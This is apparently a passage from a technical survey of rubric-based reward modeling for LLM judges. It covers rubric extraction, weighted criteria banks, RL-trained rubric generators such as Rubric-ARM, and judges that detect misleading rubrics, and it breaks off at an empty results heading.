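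1. A model that can read images writes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair.
2. A verifier checks whether each candidate leads to the right choice on the pair it came from.
3. If a candidate fails, the model revises it up to five times, then discards it if it still fails.
4. The model merges the surviving candidates into one rubric for the whole task.

The resulting rubric for generated images has ten themes, including lighting, anatomy and legible text. Building it took as few as 100 labelled pairs and no training. It raised judges' agreement with human choices by 1.7 to 6.3 points, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

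Extracting more candidates helped further. On HPDv3, a dataset of human choices between images, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 67.2% of the time without a rubric, 70.2% with five candidates per pair and 74.4% with 20. Rubrics from the much smaller Qwen model also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 75.9% to 77.5%. With its own rubrics, Gemini reached 79.2%. The same Gemini setup scored 78.3% in the main test, so differences of about a point mean little.

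The rubric had a smaller effect on training. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, the image generator FLUX.1-dev improved from 0.66 to 0.80 after training in which Gemini judged its images with the rubric. Training with the same judge but no rubric reached 0.77, so the rubric added 0.03 of the 0.14 gain.

The rubric also did little to reduce the judges' sensitivity to image order. Without it, Gemini agreed with 91.7% of human choices with the images in the dataset's original order, but only 61.5% when they were swapped. With the rubric, the figures were 92.2% and 64.4%. Adding human-chosen examples with written reasons narrowed the gap between the two orders to 8.9 points. Stating general criteria evidently doesn't ensure that a judge applies them consistently.

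### Weighting a shared bank of criteria

A merged rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a bank of 1,024 criteria and selects a few for each prompt. To build the bank, a model proposes two to six criteria for each of about 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, all of which the chosen response meets better than the rejected one. Near-duplicates are then removed.

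The next step measures how each criterion separates a pair. A judge decides whether each response passes the criterion and which response does better on it. For criterion i, the number zᵢ starts at 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if they get the same verdict. It then rises by 0.25 if A does better or falls by 0.25 if B does. The overall score for the pair is

F = sum of αᵢ · wᵢ · zᵢ over all criteria

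Here wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ is its relevance to the prompt. A small network estimates α from the words in the prompt and sets most of the values to zero. If F is positive, A wins.

Suppose two criteria are relevant, and α · w is 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Only A passes the first criterion, while both responses pass the second but B does better on it. Then F = 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.55, and A wins. Training treats the chosen response as A and minimizes −log σ(F) plus a penalty for selecting similar criteria. The first term is the reward-model loss with F in place of the reward gap. The weights can't be negative, so training can reduce a misleading criterion's influence to almost nothing but can't reverse it.

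The method's name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it. After fitting the weights, Sun and colleagues look for pairs that the system ranks wrongly or only narrowly gets right. A model writes new criteria for these pairs and creates more difficult pairs by writing a plausible but worse alternative to each chosen response. The system goes through three rounds of fitting, with new criteria added between them, and then selects six criteria from the prompt alone.

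The main test was RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen so that superficial features often mislead judges. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in every row of the table.

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge from the prompt | 59.0% |
| Support Vector Rubrics, equal weights | 64.3% |
| Support Vector Rubrics, criteria describing good responses instead of differences | 73.5% |
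| Support Vector Rubrics, without selecting hard pairs | 77.6% |
| Support Vector Rubrics, full method | 82.8% |
| Written by people for each prompt | 83.1% |

Equal weights lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, whereas importance labels made little difference to the policies that Gunjal and colleagues trained. This is probably because the system often finds only a few relevant criteria and fills the other places with general ones. With equal weights, the general criteria can together outweigh the one that matters. The top criterion alone was right 81.5% of the time.

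The bank also worked with four other judges, and average accuracy across all five was 80.6%. Although the bank nearly tied with human rubrics, one of the two was right and the other wrong on 26.8% of the pairs, so the bank may not have recovered the same criteria.

The bank barely helped on broader benchmarks, where the judge averaged 87.2% with it and 87.0% without a rubric. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, probably because HelpSteer3 contains few examples of refusals. Sun and colleagues tested the bank only for judging pairs, so its value for training a policy is unknown.

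### Weaknesses of the consistency filter

An extractor that is shown the label can produce a convincing reason for it even when the label is wrong. Wrong labels are probably common, since even trained labelers often disagree. If a hurried labeler chose the worse of two responses because it was shorter, the extractor may write "avoids unnecessary elaboration". A judge given that criterion will probably choose the shorter response too, and the rubric will pass the filter.

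A developer can measure the problem by reversing the labels on a sample of pairs and extracting rubrics again. If the new rubrics pass the filter nearly as often as the originals, passing shows that the judge follows rubrics but not that the rubrics explain people's choices.

The opposite problem is a judge whose choices don't depend on the rubric. If such a judge picks the chosen response 70% of the time, a filter that tests each rubric on one pair will pass 70% of useless rubrics. Requiring the judge to be right on five independent pairs reduces this to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

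Now suppose that half of the candidates are useful and raise the judge's accuracy to 90%. The calculation for each filter is

one pair: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56% of the surviving rubrics are useful

five pairs: 0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.7⁵) = 78% of the surviving rubrics are useful

The one-pair filter barely improves on the original 50%. The five-pair filter does much better, but it also discards 41% of the useful rubrics.

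Allowing revisions weakens the filter further. If a useless rubric had an independent 70% chance of passing each time, 99.9% of such rubrics would pass within one attempt and five revisions. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, about 87% of candidates passed at the first attempt, and the procedure discarded fewer than 4%. These rates don't show that the rubrics were good, because the three judges were right on 84.5% to 91.7% of pairs in HPDv3's original order without any rubric. If the verifier also tended to see the preferred image first, it could have passed most candidate rubrics without using them.

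Liu, Yang and colleagues removed one to three criteria at random from each rubric in existing data and retrained the judge. Its accuracy of 95.65% changed by at most 0.42 points. They concluded that many criteria were redundant, but the result would look the same if the judge relied mostly on its own assessment of the responses. Giving the judge rubrics from unrelated prompts would help distinguish the two explanations, because accuracy should fall sharply if the judge depends on the criteria.

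The filter can also make the data less representative. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 60% of pairs, and the judge picks the chosen response in 90% of those pairs but only 50% of the others. If the rubrics have no effect, the filter keeps 74 of every 100 pairs, and the chosen response is longer in 54 of them. The share of pairs with a longer chosen response rises from 60% to 73%, so the generator is trained on fewer examples of people preferring brevity. Training the generator with reinforcement learning has the same problem if the reward is agreement on a single pair.

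Testing each criterion on many pairs is a better safeguard. *PReMISE* scores both responses in each pair and keeps a criterion only if the chosen response scores higher in a large enough share of the pairs where it applies. For instance, the responses in most pairs may differ in length, with the longer one chosen only about half the time. A one-pair filter would accept "is concise" from some of these pairs and "is detailed" from others, but this test would drop both.

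Such a test works only for criteria that apply to many prompts. A criterion about the dose of one drug may apply to a single prompt, and few datasets have five independent labelled pairs for the same prompt. Comparisons from one ranking aren't independent, because they reuse the same responses. Even the bank in *Support Vector Rubrics* includes a highly weighted criterion that requires the formula 6p²(1 − p)², which suits one question about hitting a target. Developers who want such specific criteria need either more labelled responses per prompt or an expert to check the criteria.

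### Label biases in written criteria

Extraction also turns biases in the labels into written criteria. In the bank that Sun and colleagues built, 118 of the 159 criteria for code concern format. The people who labelled HelpSteer3 often judged code more by whether it appeared in a properly marked block than by whether it worked. As a result, neatly presented but broken code can be rated above a working program.

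A reward model trained on the same pairs could learn the same bias, but it would be hidden among the model's parameters. With the extracted rubric, a developer can read the 159 criteria and delete some or lower their weights. Biases are harder to recognize when the extractor describes them in flattering terms, such as "thorough" for a long response. A developer can look for this bias by checking how often each criterion favors the longer response. The check needs to include pairs where the longer response is worse, or a real preference for thoroughness will look the same as a preference for length.

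Missing criteria are harder to find than bad ones. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the system ranked a tidy list of suggestions above a response that rewrote the text. Its criteria covered clear structure and coherence but not whether the response had done the task. A rubric can therefore mislead a judge by omitting a criterion, and a developer is more likely to notice the omission by reading the pairs that the rubric gets wrong than by rereading the criteria.

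## Training a rubric generator on preference labels

OpenRubrics and similar methods train a generator to imitate rubrics that another model wrote after seeing the label. The generator learns what such rubrics look like, but this training never checks whether its own rubrics pick the right response. Reinforcement learning turns that check into the reward. For each labelled pair, training goes through four steps:

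1. The generator reads the prompt, but not the responses or the label, and writes several rubrics.
2. A judge scores both responses against each rubric.
3. A rubric earns a high reward if the chosen response scores higher, and a low one otherwise.
4. GRPO makes the generator more likely to write rubrics like those that earned more.

This reward measures preference consistency. Nobody has to write example rubrics, and the trained generator can write rubrics for unlabelled prompts. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* describes the same kind of reward, with 1 for a correct ranking and 0 for a tie or a reversal.

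### Expert preferences between research reports

Lv, Zhou and colleagues trained a rubric generator for long research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. A language model wrote more than 5,000 open-ended questions from a graph of linked facts, and several models wrote reports on each question. Human reviewers and a model removed reports with clear errors or disorganized citations, and experts then compared the two best reports on each question. The generator would have learned little from easier-to-label pairs of one strong and one weak report, because almost any rubric ranks those correctly.

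The 16 experts all had at least a master's degree. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. They had to read both reports in full and could not declare a tie. The guidelines suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair, which comes to roughly 3,500 hours for three judgments on each of the 5,651 pairs. When each report was better in some ways, the experts were supposed to give the most weight to answering the question, then to usefulness, completeness and coherence, in that order. The labels therefore reflect these priorities as well as the experts' own taste.

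The generator writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each question. A judge, Qwen3-235B, rates each report from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the weighted average of these ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, is the report's score. The rubric then earns

reward = preference consistency (+1 or −1) + judge's opinion of the rubric (0 to 4) + format (0 or −1)

Preference consistency is +1 if the report the experts preferred scores higher, and −1 if it ties or loses. The format term penalizes rubrics that a program can't read. The remaining term comes from a judge that reads the question and the rubric, but no reports, and rates how complete, logical and relevant the criteria are.

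The judge's rating has twice the range of the preference-consistency score, so it can outweigh the experts' preferences. A rubric rated 3.5 that ranks the pair wrongly gets a total of 2.5, while one rated 1.0 that ranks it correctly gets only 2.0. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that models are poor at this kind of rating. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked two models which version was better. From the rubric text alone, the models were right in 15% to 72% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the models compared responses written to fit the rubrics, they were right in 65% to 91%.

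### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Lv and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred report higher, with Cohen's d in parentheses.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, no rubric | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Rubrics from the untrained model | 56.1% (0.25) | 58.5% (0.31) |
| Imitation of GPT-5's rubrics | 59.8% (0.26) | 59.6% (0.32) |
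| Reinforcement learning, judge's opinion | 61.0% (0.30) | 61.5% (0.30) |
| Reinforcement learning, preference consistency | 64.6% (0.36) | 64.8% (0.38) |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 65.2% (0.37) | 65.7% (0.38) |

Cohen's d here is the average score gap between the preferred and rejected reports, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across pairs. At a d of 0.38, the preferred report scores higher on average, but the standard deviation of the gap is about 2.6 times its average. If the gaps were normally distributed, this would imply an accuracy of about 65%, so d adds little information beyond the accuracy figures for the trained generators.

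GPT-5 gained very little from writing its own rubrics without training for the task. It was right 59.9% of the time when it compared the reports directly and 60.8% with its rubrics. A single human-written rubric for all questions did worse, at 48.8%. This accuracy counts ties as errors, so it can fall below 50% even when a rubric favors the better reports on average, as this one did (d = 0.19).

Most of the improvement came from the preference labels. The percentages match whole numbers of pairs out of 574. If that is the size of the test set, rewarding preference consistency got 28 more pairs right than imitation with the smaller model and 30 more with the larger one. Adding the judge's opinion to that reward got only three more pairs right with the smaller model and five more with the larger one, which could easily be chance.

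Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical ceiling, which would leave the generator less than 6 points to gain. This is correct if the experts always agree when one report is better and otherwise choose at random. But if every pair has a better report and each expert misses it 17% of the time, two experts would still agree on about 71% of pairs, while the majority of three would be right on 92%. A perfect rubric would then match 92% of the labels. The real ceiling lies between 71.4% and 92%, so the generator may have much more room to improve.

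### Training a research agent with the rubrics

The researchers next used the rubrics as rewards for Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model that searches the web and writes reports. They tested it on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. All five versions below used the same workflow, in which the model keeps a running memory, plan and draft.

| Rubrics used in training | Overall score |
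|---|---|
| No training | 41.8 |
| One human-written rubric for all questions | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 43.4 |
| Generator trained by imitation | 43.4 |
| Generator trained by reinforcement learning | 49.3 |

The rubrics also raised the score from 40.5 to 45.2 in a simpler workflow and from 35.0 to 41.0 with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the agent.

A generator that was 6 points more accurate than the imitation-trained one on held-out pairs therefore led to an agent that scored 6 points higher. This is a large effect, since training with the weaker rubrics had barely improved the agent. However, the table has only one score per method, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The researchers also didn't train an agent with the preference-only generator, which would have shown whether the judge's rating of the rubrics matters at this stage. And because a model graded the reports,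 it is unclear whether the experts would prefer them.

### One update, worked through

The generator writes eight rubrics for each pair. Suppose they all have a valid format, and set the judge's opinion aside for now. If six rank the pair correctly, six earn +1 and two earn −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so GRPO gives

advantage of a correct rubric = (1 − 0.5) / 0.87 = 0.58

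advantage of a wrong rubric = (−1 − 0.5) / 0.87 = −1.73

Training pushes each wrong rubric down three times as hard as it pushes each correct one up. The imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer:

| Correct rubrics | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

The generator learns nothing if all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, because a GRPO group with equal rewards gives no training signal. It most needs to improve on the cases where all eight are wrong.

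When the reward includes the judge's rating, the generator still learns from an easy pair, but only to write rubrics that the judge likes. Suppose all eight rubrics rank the pair correctly, so the experts' preference doesn't distinguish between them, and the judge rates four of them 3.4 and four 3.5. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and +1, as large as if half of the rubrics had ranked the pair wrongly.

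The update also applies to the whole rubric, so if two of twelve criteria decided the pair, training reinforces the other ten just as strongly. Training can also reinforce rubrics that led to the correct choice by luck. If the rubrics were useless and the judge chose at random, exactly six of eight judgments would still be correct 11% of the time, and the update would be just as large. Such errors tend to cancel over thousands of pairs, unless the labels or the judge are consistently biased.

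### Narrow wins, clear wins and ties

The reward depends only on which report the rubric scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Suppose one rubric gives the preferred report 0.71 and the rejected one 0.69, while another gives them 0.90 and 0.30. Both rubrics receive a reward of +1, although the gaps are 0.02 and 0.60. If the first rubric had scored the rejected report 0.02 above the preferred one, its reward would have been −1.

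Judge noise gives the generator some incentive to widen the score gap. If the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.05, a rubric with a true gap of 0.02 ranks the pair correctly only 66% of the time, whereas one with a gap of 0.60 almost always does. The rubric with the larger gap therefore gets a higher reward on average, but the incentive disappears once the gap is large enough that noise rarely changes the ranking.

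Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, reward the size of the gap directly. Their generator writes a new rubric for each turn of an emotional-support conversation. They trained it on 2,800 human-labelled pairs with a reward based on

tanh(gap / 0.7)

for each criterion, averaged according to the rubric's weights. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1. If a single criterion decided the score, a gap of 0.02 would earn 0.03 and a gap of 0.60 would earn 0.69. Two smaller terms reward a valid format and weights that match the kinds of support in the preferred reply.

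On 166 held-out pairs, this training mainly broke ties:

| Generator | Preferred reply wins | Tie | Preferred reply loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example rubrics | 47.6% | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| Then trained on preferences | 59.4% | 11.5% | 29.1% |

The share of wrong rankings didn't fall. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare their reward with a plain win-or-lose one, so these figures don't show that rewarding the gap helped. Rewarding a wider gap can also teach the generator to exaggerate the difference between replies that people found almost equal, because the labels don't record how strong each preference was.

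A ranking of several responses provides more detail than a single pairwise preference, and no one has to measure how much better one response is than another. *Co-ReAct* (2026) rewards a rubric by the rank correlation between the rubric's ordering of several possible next steps and an expert ordering. With four candidates, swapping two neighbors gives a correlation of 0.8, and reversing the order gives −1.

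Ties are also a problem for the judge. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 Mini wrote rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite applied them. Average accuracy was 71.3% when the judge compared two responses and only 42.1% when it scored them separately. The paper's own method reduces ties by using the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.1, the criterion scores 0.8, while probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.2. A yes-or-no verdict would score both cases the same. The generator's reward also penalizes long or repetitive rubrics, which discourages padding them with criteria that don't affect the ranking.

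### Training the judge as well

In Lv and colleagues' method the judge stays fixed, so a good rubric earns nothing if the judge misapplies it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train both models. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two copies of Qwen3-8B. The generator writes a rubric r from the prompt, and the judge reads the prompt, both responses and the rubric, then picks a winner. Both models have the same objective:

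maximize the average of R, where R = 1 if the judge's choice matches the label and 0 otherwise

The average covers the labelled pairs, the rubrics that the generator might write and the verdicts that the judge might give. If both models changed at once, each would be learning from a moving target, so Xu and colleagues train them in turn:

1. Both models first learn to imitate example rubrics and judgments from the OpenRubrics data.
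2. The generator writes one rubric for each pair in a new part of the dataset.
3. The judge trains on these rubrics with GRPO. It earns a reward for choosing the right response and another for following the required format, which includes an explanation for every criterion.
4. The judge stays fixed while the generator trains. Each new rubric earns 1 if it leads the judge to the right choice.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, for three rounds in all.

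The judge goes first because a weak judge makes the generator's rewards unreliable. Xu and colleagues support this order with an argument about the variance of the gradient, meaning how much an update depends on which texts the model happened to sample. Let p be the chance that the judge is right with a given rubric. Let u_j be the direction that makes the judge's correct verdict more likely, and u_r the direction that makes the sampled rubric more likely. The variances are

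judge, with the rubric fixed: p(1 − p) · |u_j|²

generator, with the judge fixed: average of p(1 − p) · |u_r|² + variance of p · u_r across rubrics

The p(1 − p) terms reflect the chance that a single verdict is right or wrong. The generator has an extra term because different rubrics pull it in different directions. Its updates are therefore noisier than the judge's, provided that

|u_r| / |u_j| > √[(1 − p) / (1 − p + C · p)]

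where C, between 0 and 1, measures how much the pull varies across rubrics. If p is 0.7 and C is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.68, so the generator's gradient has to be at least 68% as long as the judge's. Xu and colleagues call this assumption mild because both models write texts of comparable length with the same vocabulary. That makes it plausible, but it isn't a measurement, and their own settings let the judge write up to four times as much as the generator after training.

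Even if the assumption holds, the result doesn't justify training the judge first. It shows that the generator's updates are noisier than the judge's, but not that they become less noisy once the judge is trained. In these formulas, a better judge can even make them noisier. Suppose p is the same for every rubric, and let U be the average of |u_r|². Because u_r averages to zero, the generator's two variance terms are p(1 − p)U and p²U, which add up to pU. Improving the judge from p = 0.6 to p = 0.8 then raises the variance from 0.6U to 0.8U.

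The formulas omit GRPO's subtraction of the group's average reward. With that subtraction, the variance is roughly p(1 − p)U, which falls from 0.24U to 0.16U as the judge improves. The intuition behind the order is therefore reasonable, but stronger evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### Results and ablations for Rubric-ARM

Across ten sets of labelled pairs, Rubric-ARM was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM, the supervised system from OpenRubrics. The paper reports this difference of 4.7 percentage points as a 4.7% gain. The gain was largest where prompts state explicit requirements. On FollowBench, Rubric-ARM reached 85.7%, compared with 76.1% for Rubric-RM. On HelpSteer3's human preferences, it reached 69.8%, compared with 67.0%. Rubric-ARM also took a third as long to judge 100 examples, partly because it writes shorter rubrics.

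One test prompt mentions the suffering that wars cause and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. JudgeLRM, another judge, prefers a response that discusses armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's judge chooses the other response because the first criterion in its rubric requires addressing thumb wars directly.

Training the generator before the judge lowered average accuracy to 72.4%. Most of this loss came from RewardBench 2's test of precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. Without that test, the difference is only about 0.8 points, and the reversed order did better on four of the ten test sets, including HelpSteer3. Removing the format reward lowered average accuracy to 72.6%, and the precise-instruction test again accounted for most of the loss, about three quarters. The training order and the format reward seem to matter mainly when the judge has to check strict requirements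 one by one.

These ablations don't separate the rubrics' contribution from the judge's. The objective rewards correct choices, which a judge can make without relying on the rubric. The format reward makes the judge discuss every criterion, but the final choice doesn't have to follow from that discussion. If the judge stopped using the rubric altogether, rubrics for the same pair would tend to earn the same reward, and the generator would have almost nothing to learn from. Xu and colleagues could test for this by giving the trained judge rubrics from other prompts, or by training a judge on the same labels without any rubric.

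### Using Rubric-ARM to train a policy

Rubric-ARM's judge compares responses, so its verdicts can serve as DPO labels. Xu and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept the pairs for which the judge chose the same response whichever order they were shown in. In another version, they then sampled new responses from the updated policy, labelled them the same way, and ran DPO again.

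For online training with GRPO, they turned the comparisons into a reward. The policy first writes a baseline response by choosing the most likely token at each step, then samples several others. The judge compares each sample with the baseline twice, once in each order. A sample earns 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times. The baseline comes from the current policy, so it gets harder to beat as the policy improves.

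| Training | IFEval (strict) | InfoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Rubric-RM, DPO | 73.9 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-RM, repeated DPO | 74.1 | 83.3 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 42.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, DPO | 76.0 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 47.1 | 42.5 |
| Rubric-ARM, repeated DPO | 75.1 | 85.0 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 44.0 |
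| Rubric-ARM, GRPO | 76.2 | not reported | not reported | 56.2 | 44.8 |

Rubric-ARM's labels led to better policies than Rubric-RM's, but with repeated DPO the lead was at most 2.5 points on any of these measures. The policy trained online scored 9.1 points higher on AlpacaEval than the one trained with a single round of DPO, but only 2.3 points higher after adjusting for length, so much of the 9.1-point gap probably comes from longer responses. GRPO with RM-R1, a judge that doesn't use Rubric-ARM's generated rubrics, reached 73.6 on IFEval and 42.7 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. But RM-R1 was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the rubrics.

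### Does the rubric help, or only the labels?

A generator trained on preferences has access to information that an untrained judge lacks. A fair test would train a second model on the same labels to pick the winner without a rubric. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, ran this test for models that judge generated and edited images. (Their system is unrelated to Rubric-RM.)

RubricRM reads an instruction and two images, writes weighted criteria with a description of each score level, and scores both images from 0 to 4 on every criterion. The image with the higher weighted total wins. To create training examples, Kan and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro each human-labelled pair and its label. Gemini wrote the rubric, the analysis and the scores, and the researchers dropped examples whose totals contradicted the label. As a control, they trained the same base models on the same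 pairs to name the winner directly.

| Benchmark | 4B, labels only | 4B, rubrics | 9B, labels only | 9B, rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRB2, generation | 65.1 | 70.1 | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 68.7 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 73.0 |
| GenAI-Bench-Verified | 77.8 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| MMRB2, editing | 69.2 | 71.5 | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| EditReward-ERB | 39.4 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| EditScore-ERB | 85.4 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 85.1 |

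Training on rubrics did better than training on labels alone in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and by 3.0 points on average across all 12. The exception was the smaller model on EditScore-ERB, which scored 2.1 points higher when trained on labels alone. The preference labels alone therefore don't explain RubricRM's results.

The rubric format may not explain them either. RubricRM learned from Gemini's detailed analysis of both images, which contains much more information than the one-word answers the control learned from. RubricRM also reasons at length before it chooses. Training a third model on free-form Gemini explanations of about the same length would show how much the criteria and weights add. RubricRM sees both images while it writes the criteria, so it has the same advantage as CDRRM's generator.

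The test also provides little evidence about rewarding a generator for preference consistency, because it compares models trained by imitation. RubricRM's later reinforcement learning keeps the rubrics fixed and improves only the scoring, which added 0.2 to 2.2 points. Kan and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final choice gives too little information, so they compare the model's score gap on each criterion with Gemini's. In one example, two attempts choose the right image but receive rewards of 0.95 and 0.76, because the second reports a difference in anatomy and Gemini reported none. The feedback on each criterion comes from Gemini's scores, not from people.

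Lv and colleagues' results include no equivalent control, because all the methods without rubrics are untrained judges. A developer should therefore train one model to write rubrics and another to choose between responses directly, using the same base model, the same labels and a similar amount of reasoning. The comparison should also cover compute, since Lv and colleagues needed 8 GPUs to train their generator and another 192 to run the judge. If the two models are equally accurate, the rubrics may still be worth the extra compute when experts need to read and correct the criteria.

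## Handling rubrics that mislead the judge

In the methods so far, the judge is given a rubric and is supposed to follow it. When the rubric is bad, the judge can do worse than it would without one. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, math and code. GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.5%. Ties may explain part of the drop, because the judge with a rubric checks each criterion separately and prefers a response only if its total is strictly higher.

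*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bad rubric can reverse a judge's verdict. A user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to another database's format in "all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human-written rubric requires the response to admit this and to define which queries it supports. The model-written rubric requires specific programming libraries and complete coverage. With the model-written rubric, the judge accepts a response that falsely claims to handle everything and rejects the honest one.

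Model-written rubrics sometimes help. On the RubricBench pairs, seven judges gained between 1.6 and 19 points from writing their own rubrics. But human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, so the models' rubrics were missing a lot.

### How much a rubric moves the judge

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, studied when rubrics help or harm a judge, then trained a judge that can refuse a bad one. They trained one judge from Tulu3-8B-SFT and another from Qwen3-8B, both open-weight models, on 5,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. The same models, before this training, wrote the rubrics, each a short analysis followed by yes-or-no questions. The test pairs came from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the rejected response is more polished than the chosen one.

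Kawabata and Sugawara sampled one rubric per pair and measured how it changed the probability the judge gave the correct response. Most changes were close to zero. For Tulu3, harmful changes clearly outnumbered helpful ones, while for Qwen3 the two were more balanced.

Either the judges were ignoring the rubrics or the rubrics contained little useful information. To find out which, the researchers sampled five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 grade each from 1 to 5. They then selected 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (graded 4 or 5) and one bad one (graded 1 or 2).

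| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Good rubrics raised accuracy by about 8.2 points for Tulu3 and 13.6 for Qwen3, while bad ones lowered it by about 11 and 12 points, respectively. The judges therefore do respond to rubrics, and a bad rubric can lower accuracy about as much as a good one raises it.

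However, GPT-5 saw the chosen and rejected responses when it graded the rubrics. Its instructions reserved the lowest grade for rubrics that would lead to the wrong choice, so the link between grades and accuracy is partly built in. The 300 pairs were also limited to those for which the same model wrote both good and bad rubrics, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

Reversing a criterion barely changes some judges' verdicts. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and gave them to Qwen2.5-7B. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. A bad rubric is unlikely to mislead a judge that responds so little to the criteria, but a good rubric won't help it much either.

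### Labelling rubrics by their effect

C2 needs examples of helpful and misleading rubrics, and it gets them from preference labels without anyone grading the rubrics. The untrained model first judges a labelled pair with no rubric, and C2 records the margin:

margin = log P(correct response) − log P(other response)

The margin is zero when the judge is undecided and negative when it favors the wrong response. The model then writes 16 rubrics for the pair, and C2 measures the margin again with each one. A rubric is helpful if its margin is above both zero and the margin without a rubric, and misleading if its margin is below both.

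Suppose the judge gives the correct response a probability of 0.4 without a rubric:

| | Probability of the correct response | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.40 | −0.41 | |
| Rubric 1 | 0.70 | +0.85 | helpful |
| Rubric 2 | 0.20 | −1.39 | misleading |
| Rubric 3 | 0.48 | −0.08 | neither |

Rubric 3 raises the judge's probability for the correct choice, but the judge still chooses wrongly, so the rubric doesn't qualify as helpful. If the judge had initially given the correct choice a probability of 0.8, a helpful rubric would have to raise that probability, and a misleading one would have to lower it below 0.5.

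For each pair, C2 keeps the rubric with the highest margin and the one with the lowest. If either kind is missing, it samples up to five more batches of 16. This produced both kinds for 4,903 of the 5,000 pairs with Tulu3 and 4,648 with Qwen3. Most rubrics have little effect on the judge, but even if only 5% were misleading, 96 samples would include at least one 99% of the time.

The labels record how a rubric affected the judge, not whether its criteria were sound. If the preference label is wrong, a sound rubric that leads the judge to the better response is labeled misleading. A rubric may also get its label because the judge happened to reason well or badly on that attempt, and keeping only the rubrics with the most extreme effects makes this more likely.

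### Training the generator and the judge

The generator trains with DPO, with the helpful rubric as the chosen output and the misleading one as the rejected output. The judge trains with GRPO on the same pairs, sometimes with a rubric and sometimes without. When it has a rubric, it must state whether the rubric is helpful or misleading before it picks a response. Rubric-ARM also trains both models on preference labels, but C2 adds a reward for recognizing bad rubrics:

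reward = 0.6 × choice + 0.3 × rubric assessment + 0.1 × format

Each term is +1 if the judge gets it right and −1 if it doesn't. With a valid format, a judge scores 1.0 for getting both the choice and the assessment right, 0.4 for getting only the choice right, and −0.2 for getting only the assessment right.

After training, the generator writes one rubric for each new pair of responses. If the judge calls the rubric helpful, C2 keeps the judge's choice. Otherwise, C2 discards it and has the judge compare the responses again without a rubric. With Qwen3 on one A100 GPU, this takes 4.8 seconds per pair, compared with 2.0 seconds for judging without rubrics.

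One weakness is that the judge trains only on rubrics at the two extremes, half of them misleading. Most rubrics in actual use will fall in between, but the judge still has to assign each to one of the two categories.

### Results for the two models

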